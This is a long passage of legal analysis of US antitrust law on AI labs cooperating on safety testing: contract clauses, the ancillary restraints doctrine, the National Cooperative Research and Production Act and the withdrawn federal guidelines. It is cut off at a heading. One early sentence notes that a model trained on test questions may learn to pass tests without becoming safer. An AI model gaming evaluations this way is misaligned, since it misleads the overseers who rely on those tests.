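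The ordinary terms of service already ban training on the model's answers, which protects the owner's investment in the model. The ban becomes a restraint on competition if it covers more than the answers, for example if both labs promise not to use a training method that one of them noticed during the tests. The tester also needs protection, because if the owner trains the model on the test questions, the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Anthropic and OpenAI already promise customers not to train on their data without permission. Google makes a similar promise to paying customers but uses prompts from its free service to improve its products, so a tester should use the paid service.

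The right to publish protects customers and smaller developers, and it helps the labs in court. The contract has to grant this right expressly. Under OpenAI's ordinary agreement, neither side may "make any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission, which could apply even to the introduction to a joint report.

The model's owner can reasonably ask for notice before publication, so it can fix a dangerous fault before attackers read about it. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days. The period should be fixed, because an owner that can keep extending it can block publication. The labs should also avoid timing reports around each other's launches, because a tester that agrees to withhold bad results until its competitor's new model has been on sale for a month helps that competitor mislead buyers.

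A veto over unfavourable results would be much harder to defend. Each lab could suppress the other's findings in return for the same favour, and both would feel less pressure to fix their models. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court ruled against the dentists without requiring a detailed study of the market, because they had agreed to withhold information that their customers wanted. Labs that hid test results from business customers would be in a similar position, and arguing that customers might misunderstand the scores would resemble the dentists' defence. A lab that fears unfair criticism of its model can ask to correct factual errors, to print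 a reply alongside the results and to remove instructions that would let a reader repeat an attack.

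## Which restrictions a research venture may include

Rivals that start a joint project usually agree to restrictions as well, such as keeping each other's secrets, not recruiting each other's staff or not working with anyone else. Some of these restrictions would be illegal outright without a joint project but may be lawful within one under the ancillary restraints doctrine. An ancillary restraint is a restriction that is subordinate to a lawful joint project and reasonably necessary to it, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. Lawyers call a restriction that does nothing except suppress competition a naked restraint.

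### The main cases

The doctrine entered federal antitrust law through *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Six makers of cast-iron pipe had agreed to reserve certain cities for one of them, while the others submitted sham bids. St. Louis paid $24 a ton for pipe that one of the six could have delivered at a profit for $17 or $18. The companies said they were avoiding ruinous competition. Judge William Howard Taft ruled that a promise not to compete is valid only if it protects the benefits of another lawful contract, such as a partnership or the sale of a business, and the pipe makers had no such contract.

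The D.C. Circuit revived Taft's rule in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.* (1986). Atlas moved household goods across the country through 490 agents, many of them independent local firms. Some agents also used Atlas's equipment and training to carry interstate loads for themselves, and paid Atlas nothing. Atlas threatened to drop any agent that kept doing this without using a separate company with a new name. The agents sued and lost because Atlas's policy stopped free riding, or taking a benefit that someone else pays for. Atlas would have had less reason to train drivers if its competitors got the training free.

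Free riding also explains the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985). An appliance chain and a building-supplies chain planned a shared building in Burbank, Illinois, and each promised not to sell the other's main goods. Without that promise, a customer could have seen a television demonstrated in one shop and bought it for less next door. The building-supplies chain later wanted to sell appliances, and the trial judge held the promise illegal per se. The appeals court reversed because the appliance chain would not have shared the site without the promise.

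The ancillary restraints doctrine does not apply to restrictions that are part of the joint project itself. In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), Texaco and Shell had combined their refining and gasoline sales in the western United States in a company called Equilon, which charged one price for both brands. Service station owners called this price fixing. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a lawful joint venture may set the prices of its own products. It explained that the doctrine covers a venture's restrictions on "nonventure activities", meaning what the partners do outside the venture.

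The football teams in *American Needle* could not use that reasoning, because their joint corporation was licensing trademarks that each team still owned. The Supreme Court accepted that a league needs a good deal of cooperation and sent the case back to be decided under the rule of reason. Two labs that set up a joint testing team may decide together how the team runs its tests, but they need another justification for joint decisions about the models they own separately.

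### How necessary a restraint must be

Courts do not require a restraint to be indispensable, but they disagree about how closely to scrutinize it. In *Polk Bros.*, the Seventh Circuit required only that the restraint, when adopted, "may contribute to the success of a cooperative venture". In *Rothery*, the D.C. Circuit declined to "calibrate degrees of reasonable necessity", but it would not protect any part of a restraint that suppresses competition without making the project more efficient.

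Two recent cases about staff sharpened the disagreement. In the Ninth Circuit's *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), AMN supplied hospitals with travelling nurses and passed the work it could not handle to a competitor, Aya, which promised not to solicit AMN's employees. Aya broke the promise, lost the work and sued. The court upheld the clause because, without it, AMN would have been less willing to share work with a rival that could recruit its staff.

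The Justice Department, which supported neither side, had asked the Ninth Circuit to consider whether a less restrictive clause would have been enough. Federal guidelines issued in 2000, and since withdrawn, contained a similar test. The court refused to add such a test to the ancillary restraints doctrine because the last step of the rule of reason already covers this question. The order matters to defendants because failing a strict test at the outset may expose them to the per se rule, under which the plaintiff need not prove any harm. When the question comes last, it arises only after the plaintiff has proved substantial harm, which most plaintiffs fail to do.

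The Seventh Circuit was less favorable to the defendant in *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC* (2023). McDonald's franchise agreements had barred each restaurant from hiring anyone who had worked for another in the previous six months, and workers who lost better-paid offers sued. The trial judge called the clause ancillary because each franchise agreement led to more restaurant food. The appeals court revived the suit. Quoting a treatise, it said that a restraint is not ancillary "merely because it accompanies some other agreement that is itself lawful", and that the defendant must prove the restraint is ancillary. McDonald's might have needed to stop one restaurant from hiring away workers another had paid to train. But the judges asked why the clause covered the whole country when the market for restaurant jobs is local, and why it lasted longer than a restaurant would need to recover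 its training costs.

The courts also differ about time limits. The clause in *Aya* had no end date, but the Ninth Circuit did not think this mattered because the parties had adopted it when they began to work together. Judge Kenneth Ripple, writing separately in *Deslandes*, thought a clause's scope and duration might be enough to condemn it. He cited an earlier case in which lawyers dissolving their partnership had agreed not to advertise in each other's territory, with no end date.

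In *Deslandes v. McDonald's*, a student note in a Columbia law journal, Sweat (2025) argues that the *Deslandes* decision contradicts *Polk Bros.*, even though Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote both opinions. The conflict is probably smaller than Sweat claims, because the court decided *Polk Bros.* after a full trial had shown why the retailers needed their promise, whereas in *Deslandes* it had only a complaint and had to decide whether the suit could go on. Still, defendants have more to explain under *Deslandes* than under *Polk Bros.*

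OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, where *Aya* binds federal trial judges. But customers in Chicago might be able to sue in the Seventh Circuit, so the labs would be wise to draft their agreements to meet that court's stricter standard.

### The test in four steps

Werden (2007), in *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine after Dagher*, sorts the case law into a usable order. Werden was an economist in the Justice Department's antitrust division, writing in a personal capacity. With *Deslandes* added, the test for a research venture looks like this:

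1. Is there a real joint project? The labs must combine work, money or skills to produce something, such as test results. If the project is a front for collusion, the per se rule applies.
2. Is the restraint subordinate to the project? It must restrict what the labs do outside the project and serve a purpose within it. A rule about the project's own work is part of the project, and courts judge the two together. A restraint can be subordinate and still be the reason a partner agreed to join, as in *Polk Bros.*
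3. Was it reasonably necessary when the labs signed? The defendants have to show that without it the project would have worked noticeably worse, and that the restraint was a sensible answer to the problem. Higher profits alone do not count.
4. What happens if it fails? The court judges the restraint separately from the project. If it fixes prices, divides a market or limits output, the per se rule will probably apply. Other restraints normally go to the rule of reason, where the plaintiff must still prove harm.

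The Ninth Circuit gave an example of a restriction that a research venture clearly may not include. Two soft drink companies set up a venture to create a new flavour, and also agree on the price of their other drinks. The higher prices might pay for the research, but the companies could develop the flavour without agreeing on prices.

A restraint that passes this test is not automatically lawful. Werden thinks courts should weigh it together with the project, so a harsh restraint could make an otherwise lawful venture illegal. Plaintiffs often cannot prove that a restraint caused harm. Aya's economist found higher prices in places where AMN had at least 30 percent of sales, but could not show that the clause had caused them. The largest AI labs may not fare as well as earlier defendants, because the firms in *Rothery* and *Polk Bros.* had little or no power to raise prices.

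### Seven clauses between Lab A and Lab B

Suppose Lab A and Lab B, two of the largest developers, agree to red-team each other's next models for a year before release. Each contributes ten testers, who write attack prompts together and report any faults to the model's owner. This is a real joint project, but the contract also contains seven restrictions.

| Clause | What the labs promise | Likely verdict |
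|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Testers do not tell their own lab's product, sales or research staff what they learn about the other lab's model. | Ancillary, and very likely lawful |
| Training | Neither lab trains a model on answers from the other's model. | Ancillary, and very likely lawful |
| Exclusivity | Neither lab does joint red-teaming with any other developer during the year. | Doubtful |
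| Hiring | Neither lab hires anyone who works for the other, during the year or for two years after it. | Not ancillary at this breadth |
| Safeguards | Both labs install every safeguard the joint team recommends. | Probably not ancillary |
| Publication | Neither lab publishes anything about the tests without the other's consent. | Acceptable for the joint report only |
| Release | Neither lab releases its new model until both models pass. | Not ancillary, and possibly illegal per se |

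The confidentiality clause is the easiest to defend because Lab A would be very unlikely to show Lab B an unreleased model without it. The Seventh Circuit gave a similar example in *Polk Bros.* of an employer who can trust a salesman with customer lists if he has promised not to compete. The clause also reduces the risk of spillover. It should make an exception for faults so dangerous that the government or the public needs to know about them.

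The training clause prevents free riding on Lab A's investment in its model, much as Atlas's rule did. Werden gives the similar example of a research venture that bars its members from passing its inventions to firms that did not share the cost. But extending the clause to the attack prompts would defeat the purpose of the project, because each lab needs those prompts to train its own model to resist the attacks.

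The exclusivity clause is harder to defend. Lab A and Lab B might say that it keeps both sides committed. Visa and MasterCard similarly defended rules barring their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards by claiming that the rules promoted "loyalty" and "cohesion". The trial judge found that this was not the real motive and that there was too little evidence of any such effect. If a court rejected the labs' defence in the same way, it would probably judge the clause under the rule of reason. A smaller Lab C would then have to prove that losing these two partners harmed competition, and not just Lab C. The labs could address their real concern with a narrower rule that testers who have seen Lab A's model may not work on a third lab's model for six months.

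Lab A has a good reason to want some protection against losing staff, because after a few months Lab B will know which of Lab A's testers are the best. *Aya* supports a promise not to solicit those testers. But this clause covers everyone at both labs, including people who have never met the joint team, and it bans hiring even when the employee makes contact first. It resembles the McDonald's clause, which kept a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring a worker in North Carolina. Safer models would not justify the clause either, because the Seventh Circuit rejected the argument that benefits to consumers can justify lower pay for workers.

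Antitrust enforcers consider no-hire agreements illegal per se, according to Sweat, although as of 2023 juries had declined to convict in the Justice Department's criminal cases. Damages in a private suit could be huge because they would depend on pay, and Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one person from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. The clause should only bar the labs from soliciting the twenty testers, expire six months after the project ends, and leave the testers free to apply for any job.

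A duty to adopt joint safeguards is harder to judge. Its purpose is plainly to make models safer, but the joint team can find and report faults whether or not both labs install the same fix. The duty governs products that each lab sells separately, so *Dagher* does not support it. It also gives each lab less reason to invent a better safeguard, and the Justice Department made a similar accusation against American carmakers over smog controls in 1969. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, since a common safety feature is not a price or a limit on output. The labs could avoid most of the risk by giving each other the right to use every safeguard and leaving each to decide which ones to install. If they insist on a common duty, a minimum level of protection is easier to defend than an identical design.

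The publication clause covers both the joint report and Lab A's separate findings about Lab B's model. The joint report is the project's own product, so under *Dagher* the labs may decide together what goes into it, as Equilon decided the price of its gasoline. A veto over Lab A's separate findings, however, is unnecessary for the tests and, like the dentists' refusal to send X-rays, keeps information from customers.

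The labs' best argument for the release clause is that neither will spend weeks on tests while the other takes its customers. Two record companies made a similar argument. Each had sold one album by the Three Tenors, and when they joined to produce a third, they agreed not to promote the older two. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's ruling against them in 2005. As Werden recounts, the court doubted that a new product benefits consumers if it can succeed only by restraining competition from older ones. The labs need their promise even less, because joint testing can go ahead without it. Each could hand over its model when its own safety staff first receive it, and still release it whenever it chooses. A court would therefore probably judge the clause separately from the testing, as an output restraint.

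Under *Rothery*, an overbroad restraint loses protection only to the extent that it is too broad, so one bad clause need not make the others illegal. But Taft warned that even ancillary restraints are unlawful if they are part of a plan to monopolize a market, and a plaintiff would point to the release clause as evidence of such a plan. A clause that passes this test may also still be on the list of conduct that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the federal statute on research ventures, leaves unprotected.

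When the labs sign the agreement, they should write down why they need each restriction. Courts consider what a restriction could contribute when the labs agreed to it, and a reason first given in a legal brief years later will look like an excuse.

### Why safety must count as a benefit to competition

Lab A and Lab B could not defend any of the seven clauses just by arguing that it makes AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the case about the ban on competitive bidding, the courts did not decide whether bidding on price led to dangerous work, because in the Supreme Court's view Congress had already decided that competition produces better results.

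Under the decision, the labs can still rely on safety, but they have to show that it benefits competition. If they argue that the race to release new models is dangerous and that their agreement slows it down, they are repeating the engineers' argument and will probably lose. They could instead argue that the joint team finds faults that each lab's own testers miss, so customers get more reliable models and each lab spends less to find a fault. Better quality and lower costs are benefits to competition. To prove them, the labs could count the faults that only the joint team found, or produce contracts in which customers asked for such testing.

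This approach works for the testing and the clauses that make it possible, but it does little for the release clause, because that clause can add safety only by keeping a model off the market.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how much room *Professional Engineers* (1978) leaves for safety arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked a group of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, and published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*. One said that the decision arguably bars weighing safety against lost competition, and that agencies lack the expertise to do it. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Both views are compatible with treating a more reliable model as a better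 product.

The best reply to *Professional Engineers* is that competition gives buyers the safety they are willing to pay for, which may be too little when other people bear the danger. A company that rents a model to write its software will not pay much extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a virus. An agreement that fixes this problem arguably corrects a market failure. Felstead sees some merit in a related argument that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause after a failed safety test, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not parties to any transaction.

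The trouble with this reply is that the engineers could have said much the same, since the people on a collapsing bridge did not hire its designer. AI may endanger far more people than any bridge, but a judge who accepted that difference as a defence would have to decide how much lost competition a given danger justifies. The Supreme Court has left that choice to Congress.

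## The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress eased antitrust law for joint research long before frontier AI labs existed, though it has not said how much competition the country should give up for safer AI. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA) guarantees that courts will judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets the ventures avoid treble damages if they notify the government. Most joint safety testing would qualify for both protections if the labs put their agreement in writing, but an agreement to delay releasing a model would qualify for neither.

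### How the law developed

Congress passed the original law in 1984, when computer companies had recently formed a research consortium called MCC and worried about antitrust suits. According to a history that Felstead quotes, supporters argued that companies' fear of lawsuits and of the per se rule was holding back American technology. The 1984 law covered only research and development. In 1993 Congress added joint production, gave the Act its present name and expanded the list of unprotected conduct from three items to eight. A 2004 amendment added organizations that write technical standards.

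In findings added in 1993 and reprinted in the U.S. Code (2022), Congress said that businesses might have wrongly believed antitrust law prevented useful cooperation, and that clearer rules would help. Courts already tended to apply the rule of reason to genuine research ventures, so the Act's main practical benefit is the lower damages.

### Which joint work the Act covers

The Act defines a joint venture as "any group of activities" that two or more companies or people carry out for one of several purposes, including experimentation, testing basic engineering techniques, and collecting and exchanging research information. Red-teaming is a form of experiment, and a shared file of safety incidents is a collection of research information, so both easily fit this definition.

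The list also includes the "experimental production and testing of models", which Felstead cites in support of joint red-teaming. The drafters in 1984 probably meant engineering models, but the labs can rely on the other purposes.

The Act also lists product testing, but only for products that the venture itself makes. When two labs test each other's models, each model is made by one lab rather than by the venture, so the labs should describe their work as experimentation. They may keep the results private, patent them or license them.

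### What the Act leaves out

The Act removes eight kinds of conduct from its definition of a joint venture.

| Excluded conduct | Exception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | Information the venture reasonably needs | Testers tell each other what their next models will cost. |
| Restricting or requiring what a member markets, distributes or provides | Sharing the venture's own products among members; licensing its inventions | Neither lab sells its model until both models pass. |
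| Restricting a member's other research, or its use of outside inventions | Terms reasonably needed to stop misuse of confidential information | Neither lab tests models with a third developer. |
| Dividing a market | None | One lab sells to hospitals and the other to banks. |
| Exchanging information on members' own production | Information the venture reasonably needs | The labs compare their computing budgets for the coming year. |
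| Restricting or requiring members' own production | None | Both labs cap the size of their next models. |
| Using existing facilities for the venture's production | A new product or technology | The venture runs an existing model in a member's old data centre. |
| Placing other restrictions on members | Terms the venture reasonably needs | Neither lab hires the other's staff. |

The Act leaves this conduct to ordinary antitrust law, including the ancillary restraints doctrine, rather than forbidding it. The rest of the venture should keep the Act's protection.

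The exclusions are sometimes stricter than that doctrine. The Act allows limits on a member's other research only to protect confidential information, so Lab A and Lab B could not bring their exclusivity clause within the Act by arguing that it kept both sides committed. The narrower six-month rule for individual testers is much more likely to fall within the Act.

The duty to install every joint safeguard also falls outside the Act, because it governs the products each lab sells. It is less clear whether the Act covers the promise not to train on the other lab's answers. The promise protects confidential information, but a plaintiff could call it a restriction on how each lab produces its own models, for which there is no exception. A court would probably side with the labs, since the exception for confidential information would otherwise protect very little in AI research.

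### The rule of reason guarantee

A court must judge a protected venture by its reasonableness and may not hold it illegal per se. This rule applies under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The labs do not need to file anything to get this protection.

The labs need a contract. Felstead points out that the Act's definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include cooperation without one, but the guarantee covers only a person "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture". This clause does not require a written contract, so an oral agreement might be enough, although the labs could have trouble proving what they had agreed.

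The Act also requires courts to consider effects on competition in "properly defined" markets, which can be markets for research and development as well as for products, processes and services. For two labs that red-team each other's models, one relevant market might be AI safety research. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes also do this research, so many researchers would remain outside the joint team. Far fewer companies sell frontier models, so a plaintiff would focus on that market.

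This wording should help defendants, because plaintiffs will find it harder to prove harm without precisely defining the market. The same provision requires courts to consider worldwide capacity where appropriate. The labs could argue that customers can also buy from Chinese developers, whose best models are some months behind. That argument would be weak for customers that cannot use Chinese models, such as some defence contractors.

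### Damages and legal fees

If business customers prove that a joint programme cost them $100 million, the labs ordinarily owe $300 million plus the customers' legal fees. If the labs had notified the government of the programme and the loss came from conduct the notification covered, they owe $100 million plus interest and legal fees.

Interest normally runs from the earliest date on which the customers can show they were injured until the day of judgment. The rate is the one federal courts use for unpaid judgments. At 4 percent, four years of simple interest would bring the total to $116 million, which is $184 million less than the ordinary award.

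The difference also affects settlements. If the customers have a one-in-ten chance of winning, their claim is worth about $30 million under the ordinary rule but less than $12 million against a notified venture. Fewer lawyers would take on a long case for the smaller sum.

State attorneys general and plaintiffs who sue under state law are likewise limited to actual damages. But the Act does not mention the separate provision that gives the federal government treble damages for its own losses. A federal agency that overpaid for AI models could apparently still claim three times the overcharge.

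The rules on legal fees apply with or without notification. A plaintiff who substantially wins recovers its costs and a reasonable attorney's fee, as in other antitrust cases. A defendant who substantially wins can recover the same if the plaintiff's claim, or its conduct in the case, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Winning defendants get no such award in an ordinary antitrust case, but the labs could win and still not qualify for one, because a plaintiff can lose a reasonable claim brought in good faith.

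### How notification works

If two labs sign a written agreement on January 1, 2027, either lab, acting for the venture, has 90 days, until April 1, to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC. The notification names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. If a member later joins or leaves, the venture has another 90 days to report the change.

The government then has 30 days to publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, its official journal. The notice names the parties and describes their planned work in general terms. The labs can review the notice before publication and withdraw their notification, but then they lose the limit on damages. The limit takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the government is late. Labs that filed on the last permitted day would have the limit by May 1.

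The government often publishes these notices late. MLCommons, an association that develops tests for AI systems, filed an update on December 2, 2024, and the government published the notice on March 7, 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025). The delay should not have affected MLCommons's protection, which began when the 30 days ran out.

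The labs can start testing as soon as they sign, because the limit on damages depends on when the plaintiff sues. A claim filed after the notification takes effect can qualify even if the conduct came earlier. Notification cannot reduce the damages in a lawsuit already filed, such as the four consumers' suit over the alleged slowdown pact.

The published notice can be short, but the notification should be detailed, because a court will ask whether it covered the conduct. The government must keep the rest of the notification out of public records, so a lab can describe its planned tests precisely without revealing them to the whole industry.

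### What notification does not protect

A notified venture can still break antitrust law. Private plaintiffs, the Justice Department and the states can ask a court to stop it, and the FTC can also act against it. Notification is not government approval, and the Act bars both sides from using the agencies' response as evidence of whether the venture was lawful.

The limit on damages covers only what the labs disclosed. If a team the labs set up to study jailbreaks starts building a joint commercial model, a customer harmed by that project can claim treble damages. The labs also lose the limit if their conduct violates an earlier court order against the same venture.

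### How three safety ventures would fare

Tests of released models, such as the 2025 exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic, fall easily within the Act. The labs were running experiments and exchanging research information, and they are not known to have done anything the Act excludes. But the Act would have added little protection, because the antitrust risk was already small. If the labs signed a written agreement before the tests began in June 2025, the notification deadline passed by the end of September that year.

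A standing programme to test unreleased models carries more antitrust risk, so the labs have more to gain from notification. The programme would qualify as long as the labs exchanged only what the testers reasonably needed. Testers need to know how to run the model and where its developer has already found weaknesses, but they rarely need its price or the names of its first customers. They also need a deadline, which the developer can set without revealing when it plans to launch.

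If the programme expanded, the labs would have to update their notification. They would have to give notice if a third lab joined, or if they began lending each other chips for tests and the first notification did not mention it.

The third venture runs the same tests but also bars each lab from releasing its model until both models pass. The Act protects the tests but does not protect the delay, because the delay restricts what each lab provides to its customers. Disclosure would not bring the delay under the Act, and neither would proof that it was necessary, because this exclusion has no exception for necessary terms. Ordinary antitrust law would apply to the delay, and a court might find it illegal per se.

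Suppose customers prove that the delay cost them $80 million and that another part of the programme cost them $20 million. Only the $80 million is trebled, so the labs owe $240 million for the delay and $20 million for the rest, before interest and fees. If a notification had covered all the conduct that caused these losses, the labs would have owed $100 million.

A milder term could also fall under the exclusion, which extends to agreements "otherwise involving" the provision of a product. If Lab A promises Lab B two weeks of access to each new model before launch, Lab A cannot launch the model during those two weeks. Early access avoids this problem if Lab A remains free to launch at any time.

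The standards body planned by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have difficulty qualifying under the 2004 amendment because the three labs would run it. The amendment covers only organizations with open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. Even if the body qualified, the limit on damages would protect the organization and its full-time staff, but not labs that helped write the standards and stood to profit from them.

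Felstead suggests that an auditor shared by several labs might count as a standards organization. The statutory text gives this idea some support, because the exclusions for standards work list market division and price setting but not limits on production. But the labs, not the auditor, would be promising to hold back their models, and the amendment does not change the labs' liability.

### Fast and informal cooperation

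Felstead thinks many kinds of safety research between labs may qualify for the Act's protection. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* is less hopeful. It argues that a researcher who finds a weakness in several companies' models may need to reach colleagues at those companies before an attacker finds it. Formal contracts often do not suit such work, so notification "will generally not be available". Its writers have an interest in the matter, since they drafted an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Banks–Schiff bill.

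If two labs have no contract, an unplanned call between their researchers has neither the Act's guarantee of the rule of reason nor its limit on damages. But a warning about a security fault carries little antitrust risk even without those protections. The Act requires a written agreement to form the venture but not a new one for each conversation, so the labs could prepare for such calls by signing a general agreement to exchange safety findings and notifying the government once. Their researchers could then talk within its terms.

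The labs have already shown they can manage this much paperwork. Felstead notes that the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage in 2026 on a testing deal they later abandoned. The objection is stronger for startups, which, according to Just Security, do not belong to the Forum and have fewer resources for legal review.

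A general agreement still would not cover every response to a threat. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. Technical information on detecting an attack would probably count as research information under the Act. A joint decision to cut off a suspected attacker would restrict whom each lab serves, and the Act does not cover such restrictions.

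### Who uses the Act

Industry groups still use the Act regularly. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) reports a change of members at CableLabs, the cable industry's research company. Department of Justice notices also cover a January 2026 filing by a consortium for research on information warfare and a February filing by the National Fire Protection Association, which writes safety standards. Another Department notice, from the OpenJS Foundation, followed in March. Most of these filings update existing ventures, so they are poor evidence of how many new ventures rely on the Act.

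Few reported court decisions interpret the Act. Felstead's discussion of it relies on the statute's text and cites no decision applying it to a research venture. This may be because notified ventures rarely do anything that would justify a lawsuit, or because the lower damages discourage plaintiffs. The labs therefore have little case law on what a venture "reasonably" requires.

No venture between frontier labs on AI safety appears to have filed by early December 2026. MLCommons comes closest. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) lists more than 40 parties to it, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Nvidia, and describes research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning". The Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu were also parties, as the Act sets no nationality test for joint research. (It does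 set one for joint production, where the main facilities must also be in the United States.)

MLCommons now publishes AILuminate, a set of safety and security tests with nearly 60,000 prompts across 12 hazard categories. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worked in the group that developed it, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. PolicyRisk's *MLCommons Adds Worldwide Tech Pals, Bids Some Farewell* (2026) reports that the association renewed its protection in January 2026. The 2020 description is probably broad enough to cover safety tests.

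OpenAI and Anthropic were not parties in 2020 and do not appear to have joined since. An employee's work in a group does not make the employer a party. If customers sued OpenAI over the tests, the company would have a weak claim to the limit on damages unless a notification named it.

The lack of filings is a little surprising if fear of antitrust suits holds the labs back. A notice of the 2025 tests would have revealed almost nothing beyond what the labs published themselves. They may have had no written agreement to report, or their lawyers may have thought the risk too small to justify filing. Felstead's explanation, that uncertainty itself deters cooperation, would apply better to projects the labs never started.

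### Proposals to amend the Act

In a 2026 article, Felstead proposes letting the Act cover some agreed pauses. His exception would apply to output restraints that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The restraints would have to respond to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or "emergent dangerous capabilities". He does not specify who would review the pause.

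The amendment would give the labs only limited protection. It would exempt a pause from the per se rule and, after notification, from treble damages. But the labs would still have to defend the pause under the rule of reason, and customers could easily show that leading labs had held back products that customers wanted to buy. Under *Professional Engineers*, the labs could not reply that competition in those products was too dangerous. According to Just Security, public safety arguments also do badly under the rule of reason. For Felstead's exception to work, Congress would probably have to tell courts to count reduced catastrophic risk as a benefit.

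A smaller change would extend the guarantee of rule-of-reason review to cooperation without a contract. This would answer much of Just Security's objection, because researchers could respond to an urgent fault before their lawyers had drafted a contract. Congress could still require a written agreement for lower damages, so that companies would have a reason to disclose long-term projects.

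## The withdrawn federal guidelines and the enforcers' current position

The NCRPA governs how courts treat a research venture, but labs also want to know whether the government is likely to challenge one. Company lawyers could once consult the FTC and Justice Department's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which explained how the two agencies assessed agreements between rivals. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In 2026 they asked the public for advice on a replacement, but they do not appear to have issued one by early December.

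### How the agencies judged a research venture

The agencies worked through an agreement in four steps:

1. They asked whether it was a type of agreement that almost always raises prices or reduces output. If so, they treated it as illegal per se, unless it was ancillary to a real joint project.
2. They looked at the agreement's purpose and at any harm it had already done. They let it go if it looked harmless and the partners had no market power. They challenged it without a detailed market study if the harm was obvious.
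3. In the remaining cases, they usually worked out market shares and asked whether the partners could still compete with each other. It helped if the venture was short, if its members could do the same work elsewhere, and if new competitors could easily enter the market.
4. If harm still looked likely, they asked whether the agreement was reasonably necessary to achieve benefits that would outweigh it.

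Under the withdrawn guidelines, the agencies would probably have gone on to examine market shares when reviewing a one-year programme in which OpenAI and Anthropic red-team each other's next models, because they could not have assumed that two such large labs lacked market power. That examination should have favoured the programme if both labs kept their own safety teams and remained free to test with others.

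The agencies thought most joint research was good for competition. Their main worry was that partners might do less research together, or do it more slowly, than they would have separately. They saw more danger when the partners already had a secure, profitable product that the research could undercut. That concern hardly applies to safety testing, since a better jailbreak test does not take sales from a chatbot. They also saw more danger when only a few firms had the assets to do the research, which is true of some safety work on the largest models.

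The agencies were somewhat less concerned about research partners agreeing to hold back, because most research is secret and the partners cannot easily check on each other. Labs that test each other's unreleased models give up some of that secrecy, but following the guidelines' advice on spillover, such as keeping marketing staff out of a research venture, would have reduced the danger.

The guidelines did not address harm to companies left out of a venture or harm from setting standards. They would have been little help to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to launch.

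### The two safety zones

The guidelines also set out two "safety zones", in which the agencies would not challenge a venture except in extraordinary circumstances. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

One zone covered ventures whose members together held "no more than twenty percent of each relevant market", as quoted in *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Two startups might have qualified, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together almost certainly hold far more than 20 percent of the market for frontier models.

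The other zone covered research. The agencies would not object to a venture's effect on innovation if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. Each needed the specialised assets and the incentive to do research that could substitute for the venture's.

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country had "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there are exactly five, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined their safety research, only two would remain outside the venture, one fewer than the zone required. But the zone counted research efforts rather than companies that sell frontier models, so whether the venture would have qualified depends on how many research efforts there are outside it.

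| Joint research | Who else could do it | Would three others remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of public models | Universities, nonprofits, government institutes, other developers | Yes, easily |
| Study of how models work internally | Other developers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Probably, though the best open models are some months behind |
| Safety methods that need the largest unreleased models | SpaceXAI and Meta, and perhaps Microsoft and Amazon | Doubtful |

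Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic, so the agencies would have asked how independent the two companies' research was. They would also have looked at the "strength, scope, and number" of rival efforts, so a developer with a handful of safety researchers might not have counted as a rival. A university team that can study the newest models only with the three labs' permission is a poor substitute for those labs.

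The research zone would have helped fewer ventures than it seems. The agencies analysed innovation as a separate market only when the research needed assets that specific firms had, so a venture doing research that almost anyone could do was safe without the zone. When very few could do the research, it was hard to find the three others that the zone required. A venture outside both zones could still be lawful, and the agencies would have judged it by the four steps.

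### The withdrawal

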